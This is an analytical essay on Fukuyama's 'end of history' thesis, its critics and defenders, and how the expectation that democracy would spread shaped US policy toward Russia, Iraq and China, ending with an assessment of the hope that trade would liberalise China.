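The most famous attack on the book came from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who, according to Appleyard, had briefly taught Fukuyama in Paris. In *Specters of Marx* (1993), which began as lectures in California, Derrida accused Fukuyama of preaching a gospel. He argued that Fukuyama treats liberal democracy as a fact when events are favourable, as in 1989, and as an ideal when they are not, so wars and famines never count against it. This is a good objection, and Fukuyama had done much the same when he told Earl Bell that the protests in Beijing supported his thesis and that the massacre did not matter.

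Derrida was less careful with his evidence. He wrote that violence, inequality, exclusion, famine and economic oppression had never affected so many human beings. Even if this was true in 1993, the world's population had more than doubled since 1945, so a record number of victims could still be a smaller share of humanity than before. He also listed ten plagues of the new world order, including unemployment, foreign debt, the arms trade and ethnic war. These are serious problems, but listing them does not meet Fukuyama's challenge to his critics, which was to identify a system that would solve them.

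Dissent's *What Francis Fukuyama Can Teach…And Learn* suggests that many of Fukuyama's critics on the left had probably not read the book. It makes an exception for Perry Anderson, a British Marxist historian, whose essay "The Ends of History" (1992) it calls "at once critical and admiring". Anderson told fellow socialists that listing the world's remaining problems would not refute Fukuyama, and that they would have to show an alternative was possible. His own reservation was mainly that the planet could not support everyone at the level of consumption that made liberal capitalism attractive, so most of humanity might never get what the rich countries had.

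Anderson then asked what might become of socialism, and found four precedents. People might forget it, as they forgot the Jesuit communities of Paraguay. Its ideas might return in different terms, as those of the Levellers, the radicals of the English Civil War, did in the American and French Revolutions. It might change into a different movement, as Jacobinism fed into socialism. Or it might recover under its own name, as liberalism had after its disasters between the wars. Huntington, from the opposite end of politics, had made this last point about free-market economics.

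Hirst accepted that liberal democracy was safer from rivals than at any time since 1914, but he denied that this meant History had ended. People could keep arguing about how to hold governments and large companies accountable, and he thought these arguments were important enough to count as History. Fukuyama would have to call them improvements within liberalism. The disagreement is partly about what the word "History" means, but Hirst was right that Fukuyama's prediction of boredom made such arguments sound trivial.

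The thesis also had defenders on the left and critics on the right. Halliday (1992), in *An Encounter with Fukuyama*, reports Fukuyama saying how strange it was that many of his European defenders were Marxists. Halliday, also on the left, welcomed the claim that humanity had made progress but faulted Fukuyama for basing a theory on human psychology while ignoring Freud. On the right, the American political philosopher Harry Jaffa titled his reply *The End of History Means the End of Freedom*. In *PJ Media*, the conservative critic Roger Kimball nominated the thesis as the silliest argument by a serious academic in twenty-five years. He accepted that the number of democracies had risen remarkably but thought that individuals had achieved this and could undo it.

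### Mueller's defence and the verdict of scholars

Mueller gave the strongest academic defence, concluding in 2014 that Fukuyama "seems to have had it fundamentally right". He reported that the share of countries Freedom House counted as electoral democracies rose from 41 percent in 1989 to 61 percent in 2012, while the share it rated Free rose from 37 to 46 percent. Mueller had a stake in the debate, since Huntington had attacked both him and Fukuyama in 1989 for predicting an end to war between developed countries. Mueller's figures are accurate, but the share of Free countries had already stopped rising by 2005. He counted Turkey among the Muslim countries that had moved towards democracy, but Freedom House has rated it Not Free since 2018.

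Mueller reached the same conclusion as Fukuyama for different reasons. He thought democracy spread much as a product does. Its promoters did not improve the product or its packaging after 1975, but elites in Latin America, Asia and Eastern Europe became more willing to buy it. In his view, a country can become democratic whatever its income, culture or history, as long as its leaders believe in elections and armed men do not interfere. He thought democracy was easy to establish because it mostly consists of letting people complain, and "complaining comes easily to most".

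This explains why Paraguay could become democratic while it was poor. It does much less to explain why, as Przeworski and Limongi found, poor democracies have failed so often. Even Fukuyama's best-known academic defender therefore did without the Mechanism and hardly needed the desire for recognition. He did share Fukuyama's view, from the 1989 essay, that ideas have power of their own. But if democracy spread because it became fashionable, dictatorship could become fashionable again.

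Other scholars admired Fukuyama more than they agreed with him. In 1999 the Harvard political theorist Harvey Mansfield wrote in The National Interest that he still thought the thesis an "overinterpretation of the fall of communism", though he marveled at Fukuyama's ingenuity and breadth. *Fukuyama Fails to Answer the Basic Questions of Liberal Political Theory*, published in Liberal Currents, calls the original essay "a seminar paper edited down for popular consumption". By the time The Point reviewed his later work, around 2015, critics had routinely attacked him for two decades.

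Scholars adopted the phrase "the end of history", usually to disagree with it, but did not widely adopt the thesis Fukuyama defended. Far more people in the 1990s, especially those who worked on democracy aid, held the looser assumption that countries leaving dictatorship were probably on their way to democracy. They had mostly drawn it from the events of the previous fifteen years, and would very likely have held it even if Fukuyama had never given his lecture.

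## Democracy promotion from Clinton to the Iraq war

From 1993, American governments based part of their foreign policy on the expectation that countries leaving dictatorship would become democratic. Officials mixed three claims: that democracy will spread, that the United States can spread it, and that the United States should. A person can hold any one without the others. Someone who is sure that democracy will spread anyway has little reason to fund efforts to spread it, and even less reason to go to war for it.

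### Enlargement

Promoting democracy was official policy before Bill Clinton became president. In the last month of George H. W. Bush's term, his administration issued a *National Security Strategy of the United States* (White House 1993) with a chapter called "The Promotion of Peace and Democracy". But Clinton lacked a replacement for containment, the policy of holding back the Soviet Union, and critics thought he was improvising in Bosnia, Haiti and Somalia. According to First Things' *A Foreign Policy of Avoidance*, his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, proposed a new strategy on 21 September 1993 in response to these critics.

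In his speech *From Containment to Enlargement* (Lake 1993), Lake called for enlarging "the world's free community of market democracies". He said that the number of democracies had nearly doubled in ten years, but he rejected the two fashionable theories of the day, saying that "we have arrived at neither the end of history nor a clash of civilizations". He thought Americans had an immense opportunity and must not waste it, which implies that the outcome was uncertain and depended partly on what the United States did. He also warned, as Huntington had, that waves of democracy are often followed by reverse waves, and told his audience to expect setbacks.

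Lake argued that new democracies make Americans safer because democracies "tend not to wage war on each other or sponsor terrorism". Clinton made the claim about war without that qualification in his State of the Union address of January 1994, saying that democracies "don't attack each other". The idea that democracies rarely fight each other, known as the democratic peace, is a finding about established democracies, but the countries Lake hoped to help were new ones. In 1995 the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries in transition were more likely to go to war than stable democracies or stable dictatorships.

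Lake's highest priority was to strengthen the existing democracies of North America, Europe and Japan. Next, he wanted the United States to support new democracies where it had most at stake, such as those with nuclear weapons, large economies or people who might become refugees. He also wanted it to isolate "backlash" states such as Iran and Iraq, and to strike back if they directly threatened Americans. Humanitarian aid came last. He called the strategy "not a democratic crusade", ruled out spreading American institutions by force, and said that other interests would sometimes require the United States to defend dictatorships. These exceptions meant that an official could follow the strategy without ever putting democracy ahead of another interest.

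Lake's one real prediction was that dictatorships that free their economies must sooner or later let information flow and tolerate a middle class of entrepreneurs, and that both lead in time to demands for democracy. Chile under Pinochet had shown that markets could thrive without democracy for a while, but Lake thought they could not do so forever. His reasoning is close to the middle-class argument that Fukuyama had found incomplete in 1992. Lake applied it to China too, although the examples he named, Chile and South Korea, were far more open to American pressure than China was.

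The following July the administration turned the speech into *A National Security Strategy of Engagement and Enlargement* (White House 1994). The strategy dealt with military security first, then prosperity, then democracy, and justified promoting democracy largely by its contribution to the other two. In his *Statement on the National Security Strategy Report*, Clinton (1994) called protecting the nation's security his administration's "foremost mission". The word "enlargement" never caught on with the public, though The Moscow Times' *The US Role in the New World Order* credits the idea with shaping the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for cooperating with former communist countries.

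### Russia as a test

Lake called the former Soviet Union the most important case for his strategy. He said that if the United States could help consolidate reform there, a former threat might become a partner. Russian reformers and their Western advisers had a more definite theory, that people who owned property would want courts to protect it and would resist any return to communism.

On the day Lake spoke, President Boris Yeltsin unconstitutionally dissolved Russia's parliament, and Clinton backed him. *Steering Around the Potholes*, a column about Lake's speech, called the dissolution "Yeltsin's coup" and noted that two parties with roots in the old communist regime had just won Poland's elections. In October, Yeltsin's tanks shelled the parliament building after armed supporters of the parliament had attacked Moscow's television centre. The official death toll was about 150. In December,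 voters approved a constitution that gave the president much more power than the legislature, and an extreme nationalist party came first in the party vote with 23 percent.

Yeltsin's government had freed most prices in January 1992. Inflation reached about 2,500 percent that year and destroyed people's savings. The government then gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, and most of industry was in private hands by the middle of 1994. In 1995 it borrowed from a few banks, offering shares in some of the largest companies as security. When it did not repay the loans, the banks kept the shares. One banker acquired 78 percent of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, a small fraction of what the stake was soon worth. In 1996 the new owners helped pay for Yeltsin's re-election. Clinton had promised $1.6 billion in aid in 1993, much of it credit for food, and his administration supported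 far larger loans from the International Monetary Fund. By 1998 Russia's output was about 40 percent lower than in 1990, and that August the government defaulted on its debts.

The political scientist Joel Hellman explained in 1998 why the new owners had not demanded the rule of law. In a half-reformed economy, a trader with the right connections could buy oil at a low official price and sell it abroad at the world price. People who grew rich this way wanted reform to stop where it was, because competition and honest courts would have ended their profits. Hellman found that reform went furthest in the post-communist countries where governments faced the most political competition. If he was right, democracy helped to create working markets at least as much as the reverse.

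As late as September 2002, the White House described Russia as "in the midst of a hopeful transition, reaching for its democratic future". The economy was recovering, and it grew by about 7 percent a year until 2008, helped by oil prices. During those years Vladimir Putin took control of national television, imprisoned the owner of Yukos and abolished the election of regional governors. Freedom House lowered Russia's rating to Not Free for 2004. Russia's elections had at least been contested during its earlier economic collapse, but they ceased to be during the boom.

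Poland reformed its economy as abruptly as Russia did and remained a democracy, so rapid market reform does not doom a democracy. The former communists who had worried observers in 1993 kept most of the reforms and left office when they lost the next election. Unlike Russia, Poland also had a realistic hope of joining the European Union. The economist Andrei Shleifer and Daniel Treisman argued in 2004 that Russia was a "normal country", no more corrupt or badly governed than others at its level of income. That may have been true of the 1990s, but it is also a reason to think Americans should have expected less of Russia. They had treated support for Yeltsin as support for democracy, and he used much of their support to build the powerful presidency that Putin inherited.

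### A single model and a democratic Iraq

The introduction George W. Bush signed to his National Security Strategy in September 2002 sounds more like Fukuyama than any other statement of American policy. Bush wrote that the struggles of the twentieth century had ended with "a single sustainable model for national success: freedom, democracy, and free enterprise", and that only nations that guaranteed political and economic freedom could assure their future prosperity.

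Fukuyama had argued nearly the opposite in 1992, when he called a market economy under an authoritarian state the "truly winning combination" for growth. Bush's claim is easier to test, and China's growth since 2002 is strong evidence against it.

The introduction is mostly about defence. Bush called protecting the nation the "first and fundamental commitment" of the government, and promised to act against threats "before they are fully formed". He then turned to spreading democracy. Lake had wanted to isolate Iraq, but Bush was preparing the public for an attack on it.

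In October 1998 Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, and promote a democratic government in his place. The law did not authorise an invasion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the usual argument for removing him was security. Kagan and Kristol (2001), in *Right War*, made this argument without mentioning democracy. They wrote that Saddam might soon have chemical, biological and even nuclear weapons, and that the United States did not need proof that he had helped the attackers.

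In a February 2003 speech to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, George W. Bush said that a free Iraq would be an inspiring example to its neighbours, and that stable, free nations do not breed "ideologies of murder". He pointed out that people had once thought Germany and Japan incapable of democracy too. Both countries are fair counterexamples to the claim that some cultures can never be democratic, but they were poor guides to how quickly Iraq would change, because they already had strong states, industrial economies and some experience of elected government before the Americans arrived.

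Officials' accounts suggest that spreading democracy was not the main reason for the Iraq war. In May 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told Vanity Fair that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because everyone in the government could agree on them. He thought Saddam's treatment of Iraqis was a reason to help them, but not enough by itself to risk American lives on such a scale. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, sees the neoconservatives' long campaign against Saddam as a primary influence on Bush's policy. Its evidence includes notes that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld used in November 2001 when he met the general planning the war. The notes list possible triggers for war, including an Iraqi move against the Kurds and a dispute over weapons inspections.

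The expectation that democracy would spread had more influence on planning for the aftermath. In *After Neoconservatism*, Fukuyama (2006) wrote that the war's supporters seemed to think of democracy as "a kind of default condition" to which societies return once the dictator is gone. He cited the journalist George Packer's report that the Pentagon planned to cut American forces to some 25,000 by the end of the summer after the invasion. The plan fits his explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Rumsfeld disliked nation-building and wanted the troops out whatever government Iraq ended up with.

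### The second inaugural address

By January 2005, American inspectors had concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, and democracy had become much more prominent in Bush's case for the war. In his second *Inaugural Address* (Bush 2005), he made all three claims. He said that American policy was to support "the growth of democratic movements and institutions in every nation and culture", whereas Lake had wanted to concentrate on a few important countries. He called America's influence "considerable", but said that ending tyranny would take generations and was "not primarily the task of arms". He expressed "complete confidence in the eventual triumph of freedom".

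Bush immediately denied that this confidence came from a theory of history. History does not run "on the wheels of inevitability", he said, because "it is human choices that move events". The image comes from Martin Luther King, who wrote from jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that human progress never rolls in on such wheels. A few sentences later Bush said that history has an ebb and flow but also "a visible direction, set by liberty and the Author of Liberty".

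These statements are consistent if God intends people to be free, or if people can be relied on to choose freedom eventually, and Bush believed both. But his forecast was bolder than that of Fukuyama, who had hedged and had described causes that other people could examine. Bush offered less support for his forecast, gave no date for it, and did not say what would count as evidence against it.

Bush came closest to Fukuyama when he said that every person has dignity, that "no one is fit to be a master" and that nobody deserves to be a slave. His words recall the Hegelian account of masters and slaves in Fukuyama's 1992 book, but Bush said that people have dignity because they bear the image of their Maker, and Abraham Lincoln had already defined democracy as being neither a slave nor a master. That month Bush also told reporters to read *The Case for Democracy*, by the former Soviet dissident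 Natan Sharansky, if they wanted to understand his foreign policy.

Iraqis voted ten days after the speech. Over the next year, as Fukuyama noted, Iraqi voters favoured Shiite parties close to Iran, the Muslim Brotherhood did well in Egypt, and Hamas won the Palestinian election. The administration cut off aid to the Hamas government and eased its pressure on Egypt's dictator to reform. Iraq still holds competitive elections, but Freedom House has always rated it Not Free.

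### Fukuyama and the war

Fukuyama had helped make the case for removing Saddam. Neoconservatives were a loose group of intellectuals, many of them once on the left, who by the 1990s wanted the United States to use its power against hostile dictatorships. Fukuyama had studied with some of them and had twice worked for Wolfowitz. In January 1998 he was one of eighteen people who signed the *Letter to President Clinton on Iraq* (Abrams, Armitage and colleagues 1998), which called for Saddam's removal and a "willingness to undertake military action". The letter warned of danger to American troops, to allies such as Israel and to the world's oil supply, and did not mention democracy.

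He signed a second letter that May, from the Project for the New American Century (PNAC), a small neoconservative think tank. PNAC's *Letter to Gingrich and Lott on Iraq* (1998) asked the leaders of Congress to aim for "a peaceful and democratic Iraq", and said this would not be easy. Fukuyama also signed the group's open letter to Bush of 20 September 2001, which, as Lobe (2005) recalls, urged regime change "even if evidence does not link Iraq directly" to the attacks.

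Fukuyama broke with the Iraq war's supporters in 2004, after hearing Charles Krauthammer defend the invasion in a speech. Postel's *Fukuyama's moment* summarises Fukuyama's reply in *The National Interest*. Fukuyama found it strange that neoconservatives, who had spent a generation warning that ambitious government programmes at home backfire, expected to transform Iraq and then the whole Middle East. He counted about eighteen American attempts at nation-building since the conquest of the Philippines in 1899 and judged their overall record poor.

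Krauthammer answered that Fukuyama had never predicted any of this before the war: "He waited a year to ascertain wind direction, then predicted what had already occurred." Fukuyama told Postel that he had doubted the war was worth the risk but had kept quiet because "everybody was so determined to do it". Krauthammer was right about the timing, and his criticism of Fukuyama's conduct is fair, but it has no bearing on whether Iraq was ready for democracy. In August 2004 Fukuyama still called himself a "dyed-in-the-wool neoconservative", according to The National Interest's *The Neoconservatism of Francis Fukuyama*. That November he voted for John Kerry over Bush, The American Prospect reports.

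In his 2006 essay, Fukuyama wrote that neoconservatism had become "something I can no longer support". He described *The End of History* as "a kind of Marxist argument", in which societies evolve slowly towards liberal democracy instead of communism. Borrowing from the political scientist Ken Jowitt, he called the war's supporters Leninists because they believed that power and will could push history along. Lenin had tried to bring socialism to Russia before it developed the advanced capitalism that Marx thought must come first, and Fukuyama believed the Americans had likewise tried to bring democracy to Iraq before the conditions for it existed.

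The distinction is useful, but too generous to Fukuyama's book. He later said that the book was "in the end an argument about modernization", and that people everywhere first want to live in a rich, technologically advanced society. He said it was a misreading to think he had described a universal hunger for liberty. But in 1992 he had argued that modernisation by itself could lead as easily to dictatorship as to democracy, and he had used the universal desire for recognition to explain why people choose democracy. A reader who took that half of the book seriously could reasonably have expected Iraqis to want democracy as soon as Saddam was gone.

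Fukuyama's belief in slow evolution left room for outside help. In his 2006 afterword, he wrote that leadership and individual choice "remain absolutely critical". In *After Neoconservatism* he credited the United States with an often decisive role in transitions from the Philippines in 1986 to Ukraine in 2004–5. But he held that the demand for democracy has to come from inside the country and that outsiders must wait until conditions are ripe. He and the neoconservatives therefore disagreed more about when and how outsiders should promote democracy than about whether their efforts can ever work.

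Later research mostly supports him on this. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten found in 2013 that overthrowing a foreign government did not, on average, make democracy more likely. The successes came mainly in countries that already had favourable conditions, such as wealth. In a 2007 study, Steven Finkel and colleagues found that American democracy aid between 1990 and 2003 had a small positive effect.

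Fukuyama still wanted the United States to support democracy abroad. He proposed a "realistic Wilsonianism" that would rely on aid agencies and diplomacy, and he feared that the failure in Iraq would lead Americans to support friendly dictators again. The war also changed what he worked on. Dalmia writes in the introduction to her interview with him that he came to see the basic problem of politics as how to build a working state rather than how to limit one.

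### How much the thesis mattered

Americans had wanted to spread democracy long before 1989. In 1917 Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to declare war so that the world could be "made safe for democracy". Lake named Wilson as a predecessor and quoted Harry Truman, who in 1953 predicted the fall of communism. Ronald Reagan told the British Parliament in 1982 that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the ash heap of history. Fukuyama was then an unknown analyst, so later presidents could have taken this idea from their predecessors rather than from him.

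The officials in charge were not followers of Fukuyama either. Lake rejected the end of history by name, and Strobe Talbott, Clinton's chief adviser on Russia, had been one of the essay's harshest critics in 1989. Several people who signed the 1998 letters with Fukuyama took senior posts under Bush, but signing a letter about Iraq's weapons does not show that they shared his view of history. Fukuyama later wrote that the European Union embodied the end of history much more fully than the United States did, which makes his thesis an unlikely basis for American wars.

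Fukuyama may have influenced policy less directly, by making it respectable to say that liberal democracy had no rival. The "single sustainable model" of 2002 would have sounded stranger before his essay. But this influence is nearly impossible to separate from the effect of the events he described. When Kristol and Kagan defended regime change in their 2000 book *Present Dangers*, which Fukuyama quotes, they appealed to "the record of the past three decades" rather than to a philosophy of history. Many dictatorships had fallen in that time with surprisingly little violence. That record was a poor guide to Iraq because most of those dictators had been removed by their own people.

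## Trade with China and the hope of political reform

American officials had a much cheaper plan for China than for Iraq. They would trade with China and help it grow rich, and they expected its people to start asking for political rights. The expectation that democracy would spread was more specific for China than for anywhere else, because officials explained what would cause the change and one scholar, Henry Rowen, named the year by which it should be visible.

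In 1993 Clinton threatened to raise tariffs on Chinese goods unless China respected human rights more. He dropped the threat a year later, though little had improved. J. Stapleton Roy, then the American ambassador in Beijing, recalls in the *Foreign Affairs* debate *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018) that the threat set one American interest against another and caused infighting in Washington. From then on Clinton relied instead on "engagement", which meant trade, regular talks and Chinese membership of international bodies.

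George H. W. Bush had also kept up relations with Beijing after the Tiananmen massacre, but hopes of reform had little to do with it. In *The Other Tiananmen Papers*, Shambaugh finds "overwhelming realpolitik calculations" in documents released from Bush's presidency.

### The chain from trade to political rights

In January 1997 a reporter asked Clinton whether engagement had failed, since a forthcoming State Department report was expected to say that every active Chinese dissident was in prison or in exile. *The President's News Conference* (1997) records that Clinton admitted he had hoped for more progress, but believed that economic change and information from abroad would "increase the sphere of liberty over time". He thought this was "inevitable" and said that nobody in China could hold it back, just as the Berlin Wall eventually fell.

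Clinton predicted more liberty but did not explicitly predict elections, and liberty can grow considerably under a one-party state. But his comparison to the Berlin Wall suggests he may have meant more than that. Two days later, a *New York Times* editorial warned against basing a passive policy on such optimism, according to Taiwan Communiqué (1997).

Clinton's own secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, was more careful. She told a Senate committee that June that progress would be "gradual, at best, and is by no means inevitable" (quoted in Johnston, 2019, *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China*).

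Clinton gave the fullest version of the argument on 8 March 2000, in his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000). He was asking Congress to give China permanent normal trade relations. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade. Congress could not prevent this, but without permanent normal trade relations, American firms would miss the benefits of China's membership.

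He started with state-owned companies. Most Chinese had once worked for the state, lived in its housing and sent their children to schools run by their employer. This dependence gave the Communist Party much of its power. He expected foreign competition to shrink the state companies, so people would leave them faster. The government would then no longer be everyone's "employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny all rolled into one", and would have fewer ways to control them.

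Talented people in China were moving to private and foreign firms, which paid better and treated them with more respect. Clinton said that once people had the power to realise their dreams, "they will demand a greater say". He also expected cheaper equipment to spread the internet. China had gone from two million internet addresses to nine million in a year, and he joked that controlling it was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

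Clinton's example of political change was Shenyang, an industrial city where state factories were closing. After a large protest, the authorities let residents vote in some local elections, though the Party still chose the candidates. A local official said that letting the masses have a say would "improve social control". Clinton was sure the official would find that freedom, once granted, could not be taken back, but the remark was a fair warning that the Party would allow voting only as long as it was useful.

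In the speech, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand". In the next paragraph he said that China's entry into the WTO "doesn't guarantee that it will choose political reform", only that China would have to face the choice sooner and with stronger reasons to choose well. The two statements are consistent if the pressure for reform is inevitable but the Party's response is not, which is roughly what Fukuyama had written about China in 1989. But "political empowerment" normally means having power, not just wanting it. A week earlier, in his *March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), Clinton had said that "of course we don't" know what China would be like in twenty years.

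George W. Bush made the same argument as a candidate in November 1999. He said that economic freedom creates habits of liberty, which create expectations of democracy. He added, "There are no guarantees, but there are good examples, from Chile to Taiwan." Once in office he hedged less. A White House page called *Free Speech* quotes him saying in June 2001 that free trade would "help democracy spread her wings". In a speech of November 2003, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2003), he said that China's people "will eventually want their liberty pure and whole". His deputy secretary of state, Robert Zoellick, said in 2005 that closed politics "cannot be a permanent feature of Chinese society". Zoellick was claiming that political change was inevitable, but he gave no date for it, which makes the claim very hard to disprove.

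### Exports and security

These officials defended trade with China on economic as well as political grounds. Clinton called the agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street" in economic terms, because China would cut tariffs by half or more within five years while the United States would only keep its market as open as it already was. If Congress refused, he argued, European and Asian companies would make the sales instead.

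Other officials gave security reasons. Charlene Barshefsky, the trade representative who had helped negotiate the agreement, told West Point cadets in April 2000 that a refusal would endanger Chinese cooperation on matters such as the spread of weapons (*USTR Barshefsky West Point Speech on China Trade, Security*). In his 1999 speech, *Distinctly American Internationalism*, Bush called China an espionage threat and promised it would be "unthreatened, but not unchecked". Dejevsky (1999), in *Bush promises tough new US line on China*, reported loud applause when Bush called China a competitor, not a strategic partner.

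The House of Representatives approved permanent normal trade relations with China in May 2000 by 237 votes to 197. The commercial argument was probably enough for legislators who cared mainly about exports. The argument that trade would encourage political reform was aimed at those who thought it wrong to reward a dictatorship. The speeches officials gave that spring are therefore poor evidence of what they privately believed, since they had an obvious incentive to promise reform and to qualify that promise in case reform never came.

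### Rowen's dates

In the autumn of 1996, Rowen, a Stanford professor who had once run the RAND Corporation, published an article on China in *The National Interest*, the magazine that had printed Fukuyama's essay. He predicted that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015.

Apart from countries that lived off oil, every country with an income per head of at least $8,000, adjusted for differences in prices, was already rated Partly Free or better, and China was growing fast enough to get near that level by 2015. Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, repeated the calculation with newer figures. In 1998 thirty-one countries had incomes per head above $7,500. All were at least Partly Free, and all but Colombia, Mexico and Singapore were Free. He assumed that China's income per head would grow by 4.5 percent a year, below the 6 percent it had averaged for two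 decades. That would take it from roughly $3,000 in 1999 to $7,500 in 2020, so he moved his forecast to 2020. He noted that the forecast seemed to be slipping by a year every year, and attributed this to the correction in the figures.

Rowen also looked for signs that the change had begun. China had about 3,000 lawyers when its economic reforms started and 110,000 by 1997, and a 1989 law allowed citizens to challenge officials in court. But he acknowledged that one report put the conviction rate in criminal trials at 99.7 percent, and that the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction over the Party. He also admitted that "no strong theory supports the income–freedom connection", and relied instead on how regular the connection was.

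In *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007), Rowen again predicted that China would be rated Partly Free by 2015, and added the bolder forecast that it would be rated Free by 2025.

All of these dates have passed. China got rich faster than Rowen had assumed, passing his 2001 threshold in about 2012, and its income per head is now around twice that level after inflation. In its 2026 report, which covers 2025, Freedom House rates China Not Free, with 9 points out of 100. China scores minus 2 out of 40 for political rights, which is possible because Freedom House deducts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic make-up of a territory. On the older seven-point scales, these scores are equivalent to the ratings China had when Rowen wrote in 2007, the worst possible for political rights and the second worst for civil liberties.

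Rowen's forecast was wrong, and slow growth doesn't explain why. Still, he deserves credit for making a forecast that can be checked in a way that Clinton's and Zoellick's can't.

Rowen misapplied Przeworski's finding that democracy becomes "impregnable" at an income of about $8,000. The finding concerned existing democracies, so it is weak evidence about when a dictatorship that becomes rich will fall. He should have given more weight to Singapore, one of his three exceptions, which the same party had governed for decades at an income far above the threshold. His main models, Taiwan and South Korea, were also small and relied on American protection, unlike China. Chin (2017), in *The Longest March*, reran Rowen's model and rejected the prediction that China would soon democratise.

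### The argument over what officials believed

James Mann, a journalist who had reported from Beijing, attacked the optimists in *The China Fantasy* (2007). He called their view the "Soothing Scenario" and complained that the only alternative most Americans could imagine was a violent collapse. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) reprints his central question: what if, in twenty-five or thirty years, China was richer, stronger and part of the world economy, but still run by a single party that repressed dissent?

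Mann mocked the idea that consumers turn into democrats. In The American Prospect he quoted the columnist Nicholas Kristof, who had predicted that people with a wide choice of coffees would soon want a choice of candidates. Mann replied that China's urban middle class might be content without one, because the far more numerous peasants would outvote it in a free election. A Washington Times commentary on the book (2007) added that many of the new capitalists were relatives of Party officials and owed their businesses to those connections. In 2001 the Party's leader, Jiang Zemin, proposed letting entrepreneurs join the Party, and senior officials did not revolt. These are good reasons to doubt that private wealth makes people independent of the state, and they were apparent at the time.

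Mann's view was unusual in 2007, but a decade later it was close to the standard view. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked in the Obama administration, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that engagement had "not brought political and economic openness". That January, the US trade representative's office had stated that the United States "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO" (quoted in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China*, 2018). According to *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), the two most important assumptions behind American policy were that China would become more liberal and that shared interests would lead to cooperation.

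Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China, replied that this was a caricature. He argued that officials expected trade to change Chinese society by giving people more varied interests and more liberal attitudes. They did not think this would automatically change the government, which they believed would require outside pressure and a change in the Party's thinking. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said in 1997 that commercial diplomacy was "not an adequate human rights policy". Robert Kapp, who led the business lobby for the trade bill, told a Senate committee that it "is not going to create a multi-party electoral democracy in Beijing".

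Johnston also argued that democratisation was never the main aim. In October 1997 Clinton had listed six areas in which China should accept international rules, including trade, arms control, terrorism and the environment. Johnston found that China had moved towards those rules in every area except human rights. Several former officials remember their priorities the same way. Chas Freeman, who had worked on China policy from Nixon's time, said the policy was "almost entirely aimed at changing China's external behavior".

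An official statement from 2000 supports him. Roth (2000), in *Assistant Secretary of State Roth May 9 Speech on China*, gave the administration's objective as a "strong, stable, prosperous and open China", which would not have to be democratic. But in *China's WTO Accession in American Pacific Strategy* (2000), Barshefsky said support for China's entry rested on "a broader long-term commitment to human rights and freedoms". Johnston, however, says economic officials tended not to make this connection.

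I think the record leaves little doubt that Johnston is right about the aim, but a president can sign a trade agreement to sell cars and still expect it to eventually bring down a one-party state. Johnston quotes Clinton's "I just think it's inevitable" but plays it down, and he mentions the March 2000 speech only in a note. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China*, a collection for students, presents that speech as the clearest statement of Clinton's theory. A 2019 column in The Japan Times answered Johnston by arguing that presidents did expect economic freedom to lead to political freedom.

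MacroPolo (2019) re-examined public sources from Clinton's time and reached a conclusion closer to Johnston's, that engagement had some successes and was not an "abject failure". Private papers would be better evidence than speeches or memories, since officials have a reason to deny ever holding a hope that failed. On the public record, Clinton and Bush both expected China to become freer, but neither promised that it would become a democracy, and both would probably have wanted the trade even without expecting reform.

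### Where the chain broke

Most of the steps expected to lead from trade to political reform did occur. Trade and investment grew enormously after China joined the WTO in December 2001. Private companies now employ most urban workers, and more than a billion people there use the internet. Johnston cites surveys in which educated young people in cities and people whose work connects them to the world economy are on average more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese people.

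The hope that trade would bring political reform was weakest in assuming that public pressure could make the Party share power. In November 2022 crowds in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to resign. The government ended the lockdowns within weeks, but it detained protesters and conceded no political rights.

Clinton expected the Party to run out of instruments of control. It lost some of the old ones, as he predicted, but it built others. Censors managed the internet well enough, and the police can learn more about a person from phones and cameras than they ever could from a factory manager. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* reports the Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg's verdict that Washington "underestimated the resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" of the Party. Clinton had also quoted Martin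 Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who called the trade agreement the best long-term hope for China. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Lee a suspended prison sentence over a peaceful march, and in December 2025 his party voted to dissolve.

Outside pressure was also missing. Berger and Clinton both said that change would need it, yet the 2000 law ended the yearly review of China's trade status, Congress's best opportunity to apply it. Johnston himself says that the United States applied little. The more careful version of the theory, that reform would take both trade and pressure, was therefore barely tested. That helps defend the theory but hardly the policy. Johnston's better defence of the policy is that a China shut out of world trade might have been just as repressive and more hostile.

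The title of the *National Interest* article continues "It just hasn't succeeded yet", and this could be true. How much China's record counts against the theory depends on how strong the theory was. If a dictatorship at China's income has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, as Przeworski and Limongi's figures roughly suggest, it would last thirteen years about half the time (0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51). China has been above Rowen's threshold for about that long, so its regime's survival would be no surprise. If the yearly chance were 20 percent, the odds of lasting would be only about one in eighteen, and China would be strong evidence against the theory. Anyone who thought reform was inevitable within a generation was assuming a yearly chance closer to 20 percent.

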